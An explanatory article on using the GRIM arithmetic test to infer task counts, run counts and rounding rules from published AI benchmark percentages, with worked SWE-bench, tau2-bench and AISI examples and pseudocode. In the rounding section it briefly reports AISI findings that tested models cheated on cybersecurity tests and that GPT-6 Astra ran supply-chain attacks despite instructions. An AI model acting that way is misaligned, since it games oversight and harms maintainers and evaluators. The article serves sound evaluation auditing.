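# Inferring task counts and run counts from reported AI benchmark percentages

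## The GRIM test and its use on benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers and outside evaluators test AI models. They usually publish the result as the percentage of graded answers that were correct, rounded to one decimal place. Because the numbers of correct and graded answers are both whole, a small test can produce only a few distinct percentages. If a model attempts a 30-problem mathematics test once, for example, it scores 93.3% with 28 correct answers and 96.7% with 29, and no score between them is possible. A reported score of 94.6% therefore cannot describe one pass through all 30 problems. Dropping a few problems would not explain it either, because the smallest set that yields 94.6% in a single pass has 37 problems (35 out of 37 is 94.59%). The score must have another explanation, perhaps averaging over several passes, partial credit, or a typing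 error.

A *task* is one benchmark problem, and the *task count*, n, is the number of distinct tasks the evaluator scored, which may be smaller than the number in the benchmark. A *run* is one attempt at all n tasks, and the *run count*, r, is the number of runs averaged. If every task gets the same number of attempts, the number of *total attempts* is N = n × r. One more success raises the score by 100/N percentage points. This *step* is the gap between neighbouring attainable scores. With 30 tasks, it is 3.33 points for one run and 0.83 points for four runs (N = 120).

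The *rounding interval* of a reported figure is the range of exact values that round to it. For 74.9%, this runs from 74.85% up to, but not including, 74.95%. A reported figure *fits* a total N if some whole number of successes out of N gives a percentage in its rounding interval. Otherwise it is a *misfit*. For instance, 94.2% is a misfit for one run on 30 tasks but fits four runs, because 113 out of 120 is 94.17%.

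### The test in psychology

The check comes from research on errors in psychology journals. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, noticed that when people answer a question with a whole number, the mean of their answers must be a whole number divided by the sample size. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", where granularity is the size of the step between possible means. In their invented example, 28 participants answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and an article reports their mean as 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A sum of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a sum of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19. A reader can work this out without seeing the answers.

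Brown and Heathers then tried the test on real articles. They collected 260 from three leading journals, all containing the word "Likert" (the usual name for such rating scales), and found 71 that they could test. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several, even though Brown and Heathers had accepted a mean that ended in an exact 5 whether it was rounded up or down. This share of about half applies only to the testable articles found by a keyword search. The other 189 mostly had no suitable data or had samples so large that an error was unlikely to show, so the results don't show whether those articles were accurate.

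A wrong mean can pass the GRIM test by chance, and the probability depends on the sample size. With 75 participants and means reported to two decimals, 75 of the 100 possible decimal endings are attainable, so a mistyped mean has a 75% chance of passing. Brown and Heathers put the chance that six mistyped means all pass at 17.8%. With 100 or more participants, every ending is attainable and the test can't detect any errors.

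The GRIM test suits percentages better than means reported to two decimals. A percentage with one decimal is a fraction with three, which raises the limit on sample size from 100 to 1,000. Brown and Heathers ask readers to show that 29.1% of 847 participants is impossible. No whole number of participants gives that percentage, because 246 out of 847 is 29.04%, which rounds to 29.0%, and 247 out of 847 is 29.16%, which rounds to 29.2%.

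One run of a 500-task benchmark makes 500 attempts, few enough for the GRIM test to rule out some one-decimal percentages. Two full runs make 1,000 attempts, and every one-decimal percentage is then possible. Even with fewer than 1,000 attempts, a reported percentage can fit a wrong total by accident (a *chance fit*). The probability of this is about N/1000, where N is the number of attempts in the wrong total, so it is a small concern for one run on 30 tasks (3%) but a large one for one run on 500 (50%).

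### From participants to tasks

The parts of the psychological test have close counterparts in a benchmark report.

| In a psychology article | In a benchmark report |
|---|---|
| Participants | Tasks (n) |
| Questionnaire items averaged for each participant | Runs (r) |
| Participants × items | Total attempts (N = n × r) |
| A whole-number answer, such as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 | A success or a failure, counted as 1 or 0 |
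| Reported mean | Reported percentage |
| Stated sample size | Published size of the benchmark |

Psychologists write N for the number of participants and L for the number of items, so their N × L corresponds to the N of a benchmark score.

Repeated runs of a benchmark count in the GRIM test the way multiple items in a questionnaire do. If ten people each answer three questions and the researcher averages all the answers, the mean moves in steps of 1/30, as it would if thirty people had each answered one question. Ten tasks run three times each also give steps of 1/30. *GRIM*, a guide to the scrutiny software package for such checks, shows how overlooking the number of items can make valid means look impossible. It lists six made-up means for 40 people. Three of them fail if the analyst assumes a single item, but all six pass with the correct number of items, which is three. However, any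 mean would have passed the second check, because 40 × 3 is 120 and the test cannot rule out means with two decimals when this product is above 100.

The same mistake has led to a public dispute, recounted in *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint without peer review. Wisman and Shrira had reported experiments showing that men can process the scent of women's sexual arousal. Sakaluk applied GRIM-style checks to the attractiveness ratings, assuming one whole-number rating per participant, and several of the means looked impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each participant's score was itself an average of two or three ratings. The right denominator was therefore two or three times the sample size, which made some of those means possible.

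A critic of a benchmark score can make the same mistake by assuming that 94.2% on a 30-task test came from a single run. The critic will then call the figure impossible, when the developer may have averaged four runs.

### Trusting the percentage and questioning the count

Brown and Heathers take the sample size as given and test the mean against it. For benchmark scores, it is usually more useful to trust the percentage and question the counts. The percentage is the developer's own result, normally computed by software, while the published size describes the benchmark, and the developer may have scored fewer tasks or run them more than once. A discrepancy therefore probably comes from the counts, though the percentage may contain a copying error. Psychology offers some support for this judgement, because the sample size was the faulty number in several of the data sets that researchers shared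 with Brown and Heathers.

Psychologists have also used the test to infer group sizes from reported means. According to the documentation of the R package scrutiny, Bauer and Francis (2021) examined a study that reported means of 5.3 and 4.71 for two groups and a total of 40 participants, but no group sizes. Two groups of 20 cannot be right, because a mean over 20 people can be 4.70 or 4.75 but nothing in between. Bauer and Francis moved participants from one group to the other until both means became possible, and arrived at groups of 17 and 23: a sum of 80 over 17 people gives 4.71, and a sum of 122 over 23 people gives 5.30. They only tried assigning the mean of 4.71 to the smaller group. When the software also tried assigning it to the larger group, it found two more solutions, 19 with 21 and 16 with 24.

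The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean is possible for a known sample size. Working backward from a percentage to an unknown total gives a list of possible totals, so finding one that fits doesn't show that it is correct. For a percentage reported to one decimal place, the list includes every total of 1,000 or more. Narrowing it requires outside information. For example, the task count cannot exceed the benchmark's published size, and if a developer scored several models on the same tasks the same number of times, all their percentages must fit the same total.

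### What the counts tell a reader

Developers publish many of their benchmark results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how they tested it and what risks they found. To compare two system cards, a reader needs to know whether the percentages refer to the same tasks.

Evaluators often have not scored every task in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives its size as 500 problems, which engineers selected from 1,699 candidates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, reports on its benchmark page *SWE-bench Verified* that GPT-5's score rests on 477 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI itself scores 484. It leaves out the other 16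 because, for example, some tests need network access and some need software versions that conflict with the ones the task specifies.

Epoch AI expects its omissions to have a negligible effect on the score, and it may be right, but the effect could be larger. If a model solves 400 of 477 tasks, it scores 83.9%. On the full 500 it would score 80.0% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 84.6% if it solved them all. Developers have announced new models on smaller differences than that, and a reader who does not know the task count cannot work out the range.

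Averaging over runs also changes how much one lucky answer affects a score. In a single run on 30 tasks, a lucky answer adds 3.3 points, so a model at 96.7% has beaten a model at 93.3% by one problem. In an average of four runs, a lucky answer adds 0.8 points, and the same gap amounts to four successes out of 120 attempts. The reported percentages are identical in both cases, so readers need the run count to decide how much weight to give the difference.

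Auditors of AI research already expect reports to disclose both counts. The codebook of *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives a paper full credit for describing the scored subset only if it states the subset's size or says that it used the full set. To get full credit for describing the sampling, a paper must also state the number of passes per task. Some documentation omits more basic information. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard summaries of evaluations, could not establish which metric or prompting strategy was used for the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. This single example, a model from December 2024, shows only that such gaps occur. When a developer does state its counts, the arithmetic can still be used to check them.

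A search of the literature found no published work that applies GRIM to the scores in a system card. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) mentions GRIM among older forensic checks, but its own method for spotting fabricated tables in language-processing papers relies mainly on how well a language model can predict the numbers. Pleunes, in a Leiden thesis, uses AI to extract the data that GRIM needs from research articles, but does not apply GRIM to benchmark scores. The closest work in machine learning is *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) and the software package *mlscorecheck* (2023), which test whether a classifier's reported scores are possible for a stated test set.

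GRIM's arithmetic also applies to benchmark scores, since a fraction with a denominator of 30 behaves the same way in psychology and in AI. In psychology, 71 tested articles show how often GRIM flags an inconsistency, but there seems to be no such count for system cards, nor any published estimate of how often an inferred task count or run count is wrong.

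## Testing one percentage against one task count

The simplest check takes one published percentage and one candidate total. Call the percentage p, the number of decimal places it shows d, and the total N, which for a single run equals the task count. The exact score lies within h = 0.5 × 10^−d percentage points of p, so h is 0.05 for a figure with one decimal. Multiplying both ends of the rounding interval by N/100 turns them from percentages into numbers of successes. The figure fits N if there is a whole number k with

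N(p − h)/100 ≤ k < N(p + h)/100

and is a misfit if there is none. The second sign is "less than" because conventional rounding takes an exact half upward. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* gives the same test for means, and dividing by 100 adapts it to percentages.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) provides a good first example, because it prints the number of successes beside each percentage. Its subject is agents, programs in which a language model issues commands and acts on the results. One of its scores is 57.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the Codex CLI coding tool on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software-repair tasks. The calculation is:

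- Rounding interval: 57.25% up to 57.35%
- Lower end: 300 × 57.25/100 = 171.75
- Upper end: 300 × 57.35/100 = 172.05
- Whole number between them: 172

The figure fits, and the paper does give the count as 172 out of 300.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That percentage does not correspond to a whole number of solved tasks out of the full 500.

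- Rounding interval: 74.85% up to 74.95%
- Lower end: 500 × 74.85/100 = 374.25
- Upper end: 500 × 74.95/100 = 374.75
- Whole number between them: none

GPT-5 cannot have scored 74.9% in one run over all 500 tasks, because 374 successes would give 74.8% and 375 would give 75.0%. A single run over the 477 tasks that Epoch AI gives for GPT-5 does not fit either, because the number of successes would have to be between 357.03 and 357.51, and there is no whole number in that range. An average over two runs of those 477 tasks would fit, since 715 successes in 954 attempts make 74.948%.

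The test takes only a few lines of code:

```
function fits(text, N):
    d = number of digits after the decimal point in text
    P = text without the decimal point, read as a whole number
    M = 2 × 10^(d+2)
    k = smallest whole number with k × M ≥ N × (2P − 1)
    return true if k × M < N × (2P + 1), otherwise false
```

This is the same inequality, multiplied through so that only whole numbers remain. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, and with decimals a tiny error could put a success count on the wrong side of a boundary. For "57.3" and 300, P is 573 and M is 2,000. The smallest k is 172, and 2,000 × 172 = 344,000 is less than 344,100, so the function returns true.

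The percentage is entered as text because a numeric value would lose a final zero, which can change the result. On 477 tasks, "75" is possible but "75.0" is not. The scrutiny package also requires text, and its guide gives four percentages that readers can use to test their own code: 35.6% of 455 and 39.3% of 516 are possible (162 and 203 successes), while 32.5% of 438 and 21.7% of 501 are not.

### How much one figure can rule out

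There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place, from 0.0 to 100.0. N attempts can produce N + 1 different scores, because the number of successes can be anything from 0 to N. If N is below 1,000, neighbouring scores are more than 0.1 percentage points apart, so no two round to the same percentage. So N + 1 of the 1,001 percentages are possible, a share of (N + 1)/1001.

The test can't rule out any figure once there are 1,000 or more attempts. With N attempts, the range of success counts that round to a given figure is N/1000 wide, and a range at least 1 wide always contains a whole number. With 999 attempts, one figure is still impossible, 50.0%, because 499 successes round to 49.9% and 500 round to 50.1%.

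The limit is 100 attempts for whole percentages and rises tenfold with each decimal place, reaching 10,000 for two decimals. The table gives the share of reportable percentages that each number of attempts can produce.

| Total attempts (N) | Example | Whole percentages | One decimal | Two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One run of a 30-problem mathematics test | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 41 | – | 41.6% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
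| 50 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50.5% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 198 | – | 100% | 19.9% | 2.0% |
| 225 | – | 100% | 22.6% | 2.3% |
| 300 | SWE-bench Lite | 100% | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| 477 | The SWE-bench Verified tasks used for GPT-5 | 100% | 47.8% | 4.8% |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| 731 | SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 73.1% | 7.3% |
| 900 | Three runs of SWE-bench Lite | 100% | 90.0% | 9.0% |
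| 2,294 | The original SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 2,500 | Five runs of SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 100% | 25.0% |

Each share is also roughly the probability of a chance fit, so a low share means a strong test.

The sizes of Lite, Verified and the original benchmark come from the SWE-bench home page. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes Verified Mini as a random subset of 50 Verified tasks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in several programming languages.

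Published task counts for the same benchmark can disagree, even on one website. The SWE-bench home page lists 480 tasks for SWE-bench Multimodal, whose problem descriptions include images, while the page for SWE-bench Bash Only lists 517. A score of 20.1% would be possible on 517 tasks (104 successes) but impossible on 480. A reader therefore needs to know which version the developer ran before concluding that such a score doesn't fit the benchmark.

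The number of decimals matters as much as the number of tasks. The SWE-bench home page lists mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple agent, at 65% on SWE-bench Verified. With 500 tasks, that could mean anywhere from 323 to 327 successes. The page also lists an older program, SWE-agent, at 12.47% on the original benchmark, which has 2,294 tasks. One decimal would be too few to test that total, because every one-decimal percentage matches at least one whole number of successes out of 2,294. With two decimals, 12.47% corresponds to between 285.95 and 286.18 successes, so the count must be 286.

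Yu and colleagues report a best score of 45.89% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 731 gives that percentage. It would require between 335.42 and 335.49 successes. Among totals from 718 to 731, only 730 fits, with 335 successes. If the score had been reported as 45.9%, nine of those fourteen totals would have fit. Averages of two to six runs over all 731 tasks do not fit either. One unscored task is a simple explanation, though a copying error would also explain the figure.

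### The last digit on 500 tasks

For a benchmark of 500 tasks, you can check the last digit of a one-decimal score instead of doing the calculation. Each success adds exactly 0.2 percentage points, so the score must end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The exact score has only one decimal, so this holds however the developer rounds. An odd last digit, like the 9 in GPT-5's 74.9%, rules out a single run over the full set.

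Published scores follow the rule. Yu and colleagues list the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified and, separately, 29 models that all used mini-SWE-agent, with four entries in both lists. The scores range from 8.0% to 78.8%, and every one ends in an even tenth. The new scores also all ended in an even tenth when Yu and colleagues regraded the same solutions with stricter tests. The rule also holds for the three leading models on the SWE-bench Verified page of Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, on 1 September 2026. They scored 97.00%, 96.40% and 96.20%, which correspond to 485, 482 and 481 successes.

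Some papers give the score as a fraction instead of a percentage. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) reports a score of 0.718 for GPT-5 in the OpenHands agent. Three decimal places in a fraction match one in a percentage, so the last digit should again be even, and 0.718 is 359 out of 500.

An even tenths digit does not show that the developer used all 500 tasks. A score of 74.8% fits 374 successes on 500 tasks, but it also fits 366 on 489, 362 on 484 and 357 on 477. Evaluators have used all four task counts for SWE-bench Verified.

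Several scores that end in an even digit are better evidence of the task count than one. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) published the scores of ten models and first wrote that they came from the original 2,294 tasks, then corrected this to the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. All ten scores end in an even tenth. On 2,294 tasks, odd and even endings are about equally common, so only about one in 1,000 such lists would have ten even endings. The digits therefore support his correction, although no single score could have ruled out 2,294 tasks.

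If the task count is a multiple of 100, each percentage point is a whole number of tasks, so the same decimals recur in every point. With 300 tasks, as in SWE-bench Lite, the step is a third of a point, so a score given to one decimal place can end only in 0, 3 or 7. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* reports GPT-5.4 scores there including 51.0%, 56.7%, 57.3% and 61.7%. With 900 attempts, only a final 5 is impossible. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, so the step is two points and a single run always yields an even whole number, such as the 54.0% and 46.0% in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Irregular counts such as 477 or 484 have no comparable shortcut, so a reader has to calculate the range.

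These patterns also determine which copying errors the test can detect. On 500 tasks, it detects every slip that changes the last digit by one, because an even digit becomes odd. Slips in the digits before the decimal point always go undetected. For example, typing 69.8% instead of 59.8% changes the result by 50 successes, but the figure still fits. The 50% in the table is an average over all possible figures, so the detection rate for a particular kind of mistake can differ greatly from it.

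### GPT-5 Mini on Epoch AI's page

Epoch AI's benchmark page appears to contain an error. To show that its 16 omitted tasks hardly affect the results, Epoch AI compares two scores for GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5. Both scores are from the Bash Only leaderboard, where every model attempts the SWE-bench Verified tasks with mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI gives the reported score as 59.9% on all 500 tasks and says it would be 59.8% on the 484 tasks left after the omission.

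The 59.9% fails the last-digit rule at once. The interval test rejects the other figure too, but accepts both if they change places:

| Score | Tasks | Range for the number of successes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 500 | 299.25 to 299.75 | Misfit |
| 59.8% | 484 | 289.19 to 289.67 | Misfit |
| 59.8% | 500 | 298.75 to 299.25 | Fits with 299 |
| 59.9% | 484 | 289.67 to 290.16 | Fits with 290 |

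The obvious explanation is that Epoch AI swapped the two numbers. The arithmetic alone supports this only moderately, because two figures chosen at random would both fit these task counts about 24% of the time (0.500 × 0.485). A swap would also mean that GPT-5 Mini solved 9 of the 16 omitted tasks (299 − 290). That is plausible, since Epoch AI notes that for 11 of the 16, at least one run on the leaderboard's first version had succeeded, though not necessarily the same run each time.

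The leaderboard score itself is better evidence. Yu and colleagues reproduce the Bash Only results and list GPT-5 Mini at 59.80%, in an entry dated August 2025. Their copy is second-hand, but it agrees with a post the leaderboard's maintainers wrote at the time about their GPT-5 runs. The maintainers put GPT-5 Mini about 5 points behind GPT-5 (SWE-bench, 2025), and Yu and colleagues list GPT-5 at 65.0%, a gap of 5.2 points. Anyone checking the current leaderboard should compare results from the same version of the agent, because the maintainers warn that results from its first and second major releases are not necessarily comparable.

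If the official score is 59.8%, GPT-5 Mini solved 299 of the 500 tasks, and its score on the 484 depends only on how many of the 16 omitted tasks it solved. With 8 the score is 60.1%, with 9 it is 59.9%, and with 10 it is 59.7%, so no number gives the 59.8% that Epoch AI states. If Epoch AI had dropped one more task, 59.8% would be possible (289 out of 483), but the 59.9% for all 500 tasks would still be wrong and need a separate explanation. A single mistake would explain both figures if Epoch AI swapped them, because 59.9% is possible for 484 tasks and 59.8% is the official score for all 500.

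On this reading, leaving out the 16 tasks raises GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.12 points instead of lowering it by 0.1. Either way, Epoch AI's claim that the omission makes little difference to this model's score holds.

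## Decimals, rounding rules and copied figures

The interval test assumes that a reported figure is a fresh measurement, that its author rounded it once in the usual way, and that every printed digit is significant. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a genuine score can look impossible, so a reader who finds a misfit should check the figure before questioning the task count.

### Exact halves and truncation

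Most people learn to round an exact half upward, so that 6.25 becomes 6.3. Another convention rounds a half to the nearest even digit, so 6.25 becomes 6.2 and 6.35 becomes 6.4. Halves then go up about as often as down, which keeps the average of many rounded figures from being too high. Truncation cuts off the extra digits, turning both 6.25 and 6.29 into 6.2.

Common software tools round exact halves differently. Python, the language of much AI evaluation code, and the statistics language R both format 6.25 to one decimal as 6.2. Excel's rounding function and the standard JavaScript function for displaying decimals on web pages both give 6.3. The same result could therefore appear as 6.2% in an evaluator's log and 6.3% on its website.

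Python also departs from the even-digit rule for many halves, because computers store numbers in binary. They store 6.25 exactly, but they store 0.35 as a slightly smaller number and 0.45 as a slightly larger one. Python therefore rounds 0.35 to 0.3 and 0.45 to 0.5, although the even-digit rule would give 0.4 for both.

Few benchmarks can produce an exact half. When percentages are reported to one decimal, an exact half is an odd number of two-thousandths. Since 2,000 is 16 × 125 and an odd numerator cannot cancel any factor of 2, the total number of attempts must be a multiple of 16. (It must be a multiple of 8 for whole percentages and of 32 for two decimals.) One run on 300, 477, 484, 500 or 731 tasks therefore cannot give an exact half, but one run on 480 tasks can, because 30 successes make 6.25%.

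If the total is a multiple of 16 and the rounding rule is unknown, it is safest to accept a half rounded up or down, as Brown and Heathers did. In the code for the interval test, this means changing "less than" to "at most" in the line that returns the result.

Truncation matters for every total because it moves the whole interval. A truncated 6.3% covers 6.30% up to 6.40%, instead of 6.25% up to 6.35%. However, truncation does not make GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified consistent with a single run. That run would need at least 374.5 but fewer than 375 successes on 500 tasks, or between 357.27 and 357.75 on 477, and neither range contains a whole number.

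When an evaluator states some of its counts, a reader can sometimes work out which rounding rule it used. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how often five advanced models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives one rate with its count, 14.1% or 67 of 475 runs, and four rates without counts (12.6%, 11.4%, 9.1% and 7.8%). If all five models had 475 runs, ordinary rounding explains every figure, and the four missing counts are 60, 54, 43 and 37 rule-breaking runs. Truncating would have given 11.3%, 9.0% and 7.7% for the last three.

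Four arbitrary percentages would all fit a denominator of 475 about 5% of the time, so the match is fairly good evidence for equal run counts and ordinary rounding. It doesn't show how AISI rounds exact halves, because those occur only when the denominator is a multiple of 16, and 475 is not.

### Two rates from September 2026

Another pair of AISI figures depends entirely on how an exact half is rounded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests of OpenAI's models, AISI observed one behaviour in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.5 was zero, which fits any total and so doesn't help determine the number of runs.

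Suppose that AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often. The smallest number of runs per model that fits both rates then depends on the rounding rule:

| Rule | 6.25 becomes | Smallest common total | Successes (Astra, Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves round up | 6.3 | 48 | 14 and 3 |
| Halves round to even | 6.2 | 253 | 74 and 16 |
| Truncation | 6.2 | 157 | 46 and 10 |

With 48 runs, Astra's rate is 29.17%, which rounds to 29.2% under either rounding rule, but Sol's is exactly 6.25%, so its rounded value depends on the rule. If halves round up, the only totals below 253 that fit both percentages are 48, 96, 144, 192 and 240. All five are multiples of 48 and put Sol at exactly 6.25%. If AISI's software rounded that to 6.2%, none of them would match the reported 6.3%, and the smallest possible total would be 253.

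A test with 48 runs per model is a more natural design than one with 253. However, AISI wrote its evaluation framework, Inspect, in Python, and formatting the 48-run result of 6.25% directly in Python would have given 6.2%. Someone could still have rounded it to the published 6.3% by hand, in a spreadsheet or with a charting tool.

It is also uncertain whether each model or set of instructions had the same number of runs. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that an earlier AISI test of Astra had 499 samples under one set of instructions and 500 under another. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes a test with 12 completed runs for one model and 11 for the other, because an infrastructure problem had cut one run short. AISI also ran a single challenge 122 times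 across several models. Because 122 is not divisible by 3 or 4, those runs could not have been split equally among three or four models.

Unless both rates come from the same number of runs, they barely constrain the totals. A rate of 29.2% fits as few as 24 runs (7 successes), and 6.3% fits as few as 16 (1 success) if halves round up. AISI previously used about 500 runs per model, but Sol's 6.3% is impossible with exactly 500 runs under all three rules, because the last digit would have to be even. It is also impossible with 499.

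The inferred total of 48 is unconfirmed, since Help Net Security gives the rates without a run count. A reader could check the original post, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which AISI dates to 28 September 2026. If the post states 48 runs for each model, or any multiple of 48, that count would fit the published rates and would mean that AISI had rounded a half up. Until someone checks, 48 is only the smallest possible count under two assumptions, and reporting it as the size of the test would be premature.

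### Zeros that were never measured

A figure can also show more decimals than its author knew. This *false precision* often arises when someone copies a whole-number percentage into a table that uses one decimal place, so 74% becomes 74.0%.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 for developers probably contains several scores that were rounded to whole percentages and then printed with an added zero. On τ²-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user, it lists the older GPT-4.1 at 56.0% on airline tasks, 74.0% on retail and 34.0% on telecom, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini at 51.0%, 66.0% and 44.0%. All six scores end in zero. If the last digits were genuine, the four retail and telecom scores alone would all end in zero only about once in 10,000 cases.

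The scores for GPT-4.1 match those in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, report 56%, 74% and 34% for the same three domains, as whole percentages. They tested 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks and ran each four times, for totals of 200, 460 and 456 attempts. These counts make it possible to test the extra zeros:

| Score in OpenAI's table | Total attempts | Possible successes if the zero is real | Possible successes for a whole percentage |
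|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, airline, 56.0% | 200 | 112 | 111–112 |
| GPT-4.1, retail, 74.0% | 460 | None | 339–342 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom, 34.0% | 456 | 155 | 153–157 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, airline, 51.0% | 200 | 102 | 101–102 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, retail, 66.0% | 460 | None | 302–305 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, telecom, 44.0% | 456 | None | 199–202 |

Three of the six figures are impossible for four runs if they are accurate to one decimal place, but all six are possible if they are accurate only to the nearest whole percent. Assuming a different number of runs does not easily explain the impossible figures, since no number of runs from one to six over all 115 retail tasks gives 74.0%.

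The evidence for copying is strongest for GPT-4.1, where all three figures match the paper. OpenAI also cites the paper in the same announcement, for the claim that no model had scored above 49% on telecom. The origin of the GPT-4.1 mini figures is less certain. Barres and colleagues show that model's results in a chart and describe its telecom score only as "around 50%". They use the same phrase for o4-mini, whose score they give elsewhere as 42%, so the phrase is consistent with a score of 44% for GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI could have read the figures off the chart or received them from someone else.

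OpenAI evidently did not copy the whole table. It gives o4-mini 40.5% on telecom instead of the paper's 42%, and GPT-4.1 nano, which the paper did not test, 21.5% on retail and 12.1% on telecom. A single table can mix measured and copied figures, so a reader has to decide how many decimals to trust in each column.

Adding a decimal place that the source didn't report makes the rounding interval ten times too narrow. GPT-4.1's retail score lies between 73.95% and 74.05% if it is read as 74.0%, but between 73.5% and 74.5% if it is read as 74%. On 460 attempts, the narrower interval gives 340.17 to 340.63 successes, which contains no whole number, while the wider one gives 338.1 to 342.7. With this many attempts, the wider interval always contains a whole number.

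The final zeros in GPT-4.1's 74.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's 66.0% were not measured, and a reader who trusted them could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had left out 15 or 65 of the 115 retail tasks. If both scores came from one run over the same tasks, 50 and 100 are the only task counts up to 115 that fit both figures to one decimal place.

### Missing zeros and second roundings

The opposite problem occurs when software drops a final zero. A score of 3.40% then appears as 3.4%, and the reader takes the interval to be 3.35% to 3.45% instead of 3.395% to 3.405%. The wider interval allows a total as small as 29 (1 success), while the smallest total that fits 3.40% is 147 (5 successes).

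Neighbouring figures usually show whether a zero was dropped. If most scores in a column have two decimals and roughly one in ten has only one, the software probably removed zeros, and the reader can put them back. If every score has one decimal, there is no reason to add zeros. In unclear cases, leaving the zero off is safer, because the wider interval weakens the test but cannot wrongly rule out a possible score.

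Authors also shorten figures on purpose. The text of OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement gives three scores as 88%, 97% and 89%, while its table gives them as 88.0%, 96.7% and 88.8%. The first looks like a dropped zero, but the other two are rounded to whole percentages. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the text alone, so they should look for the most precise version of a score before testing it.

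Rounding a figure twice can produce a percentage that no whole number of successes would give. Suppose a model solves 29 of 233 tasks, or 12.446%. A paper prints this as 12.45%, and a later article rounds that to 12.5%, although rounding the original score directly would have given 12.4%. The article's figure is impossible on 233 tasks because it would require between 29.01 and 29.24 successes, even though the original evaluation contained no mistake. Finding the earlier publication will usually explain an error this small.

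Copied figures can also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison values for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the values published at launch. According to its change log, OpenAI also revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. Someone who copied one of Astra's HealthBench scores from the original card and another from the revised card would be comparing results from two different evaluations.

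### Figures read off charts

Some results appear only as bars or points on a chart. If they are labeled with numbers, a reader can treat the labels like any other reported figures. Otherwise the reader has to estimate the heights, and the possible error depends on how the chart is drawn and how carefully the reader measures. If the scale from 0% to 100% is 400 pixels tall, one pixel is a quarter of a percentage point, so an estimate that could be off by two pixels either way is about as precise as a figure rounded to a whole percentage.

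Software that extracts data from charts may return a value such as 51.27%, but the extra digits come from the pixel measurement. For the interval test, the half-width h should be the largest plausible reading error, not half a unit in the last printed digit.

Even a rough reading of a bar chart can give the exact success count for a small test. If the bar for one run on 30 tasks reads 93%, give or take a point, the run must have had 28 successes. With the 200 airline attempts in τ²-bench, each success adds only half a point, so the same reading would allow five different success counts.

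### What to record for each figure

Before running the test, write down:

- the figure exactly as printed, as text, including any final zero;
- the most precise version available, and whether it comes from a table, running text or a chart;
- the number of decimals in neighbouring figures;
- who measured the score, and where the author copied it from if they did not measure it;
- the rounding rule, or "unknown", in which case a misfit should survive both ways of rounding a half and truncation;
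- the stated task count and run count for each model separately;
- the date and version of the page.

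## Finding the total from several percentages

Evaluators sometimes publish percentages without saying how many attempts they rest on. A reader can then try every total in turn and keep the ones that fit all the published figures. With the `fits` function from the single-figure test, the search needs only a loop:

```
function common_totals(figures, limit):
    totals = empty list
    for N from 1 to limit:
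        if fits(text, N) is true for every text in figures:
            add N to totals
    return totals
```

The limit can be 1,000 for percentages with one decimal and 10,000 for two, since the test rules out nothing beyond that.

The method is older than the GRIM test. Becker, Chambers and Wilks published it in 1988 with code for the statistics language S, and Cox (2023), in *Speaking Stata*, turned it into a command for the statistics package Stata. *Speaking Stata* repeats an example that Becker, Chambers and Wilks took from a personal computer magazine, which gave the shares for five vendors as 14.6%, 12.2%, 12.2%, 7.3% and 7.3%. The smallest total that fits is 41, with counts of 6, 5, 5, 3 and 3. Here the 7.3% share alone would have been enough to find it, since no total below 41 can produce 7.3%.

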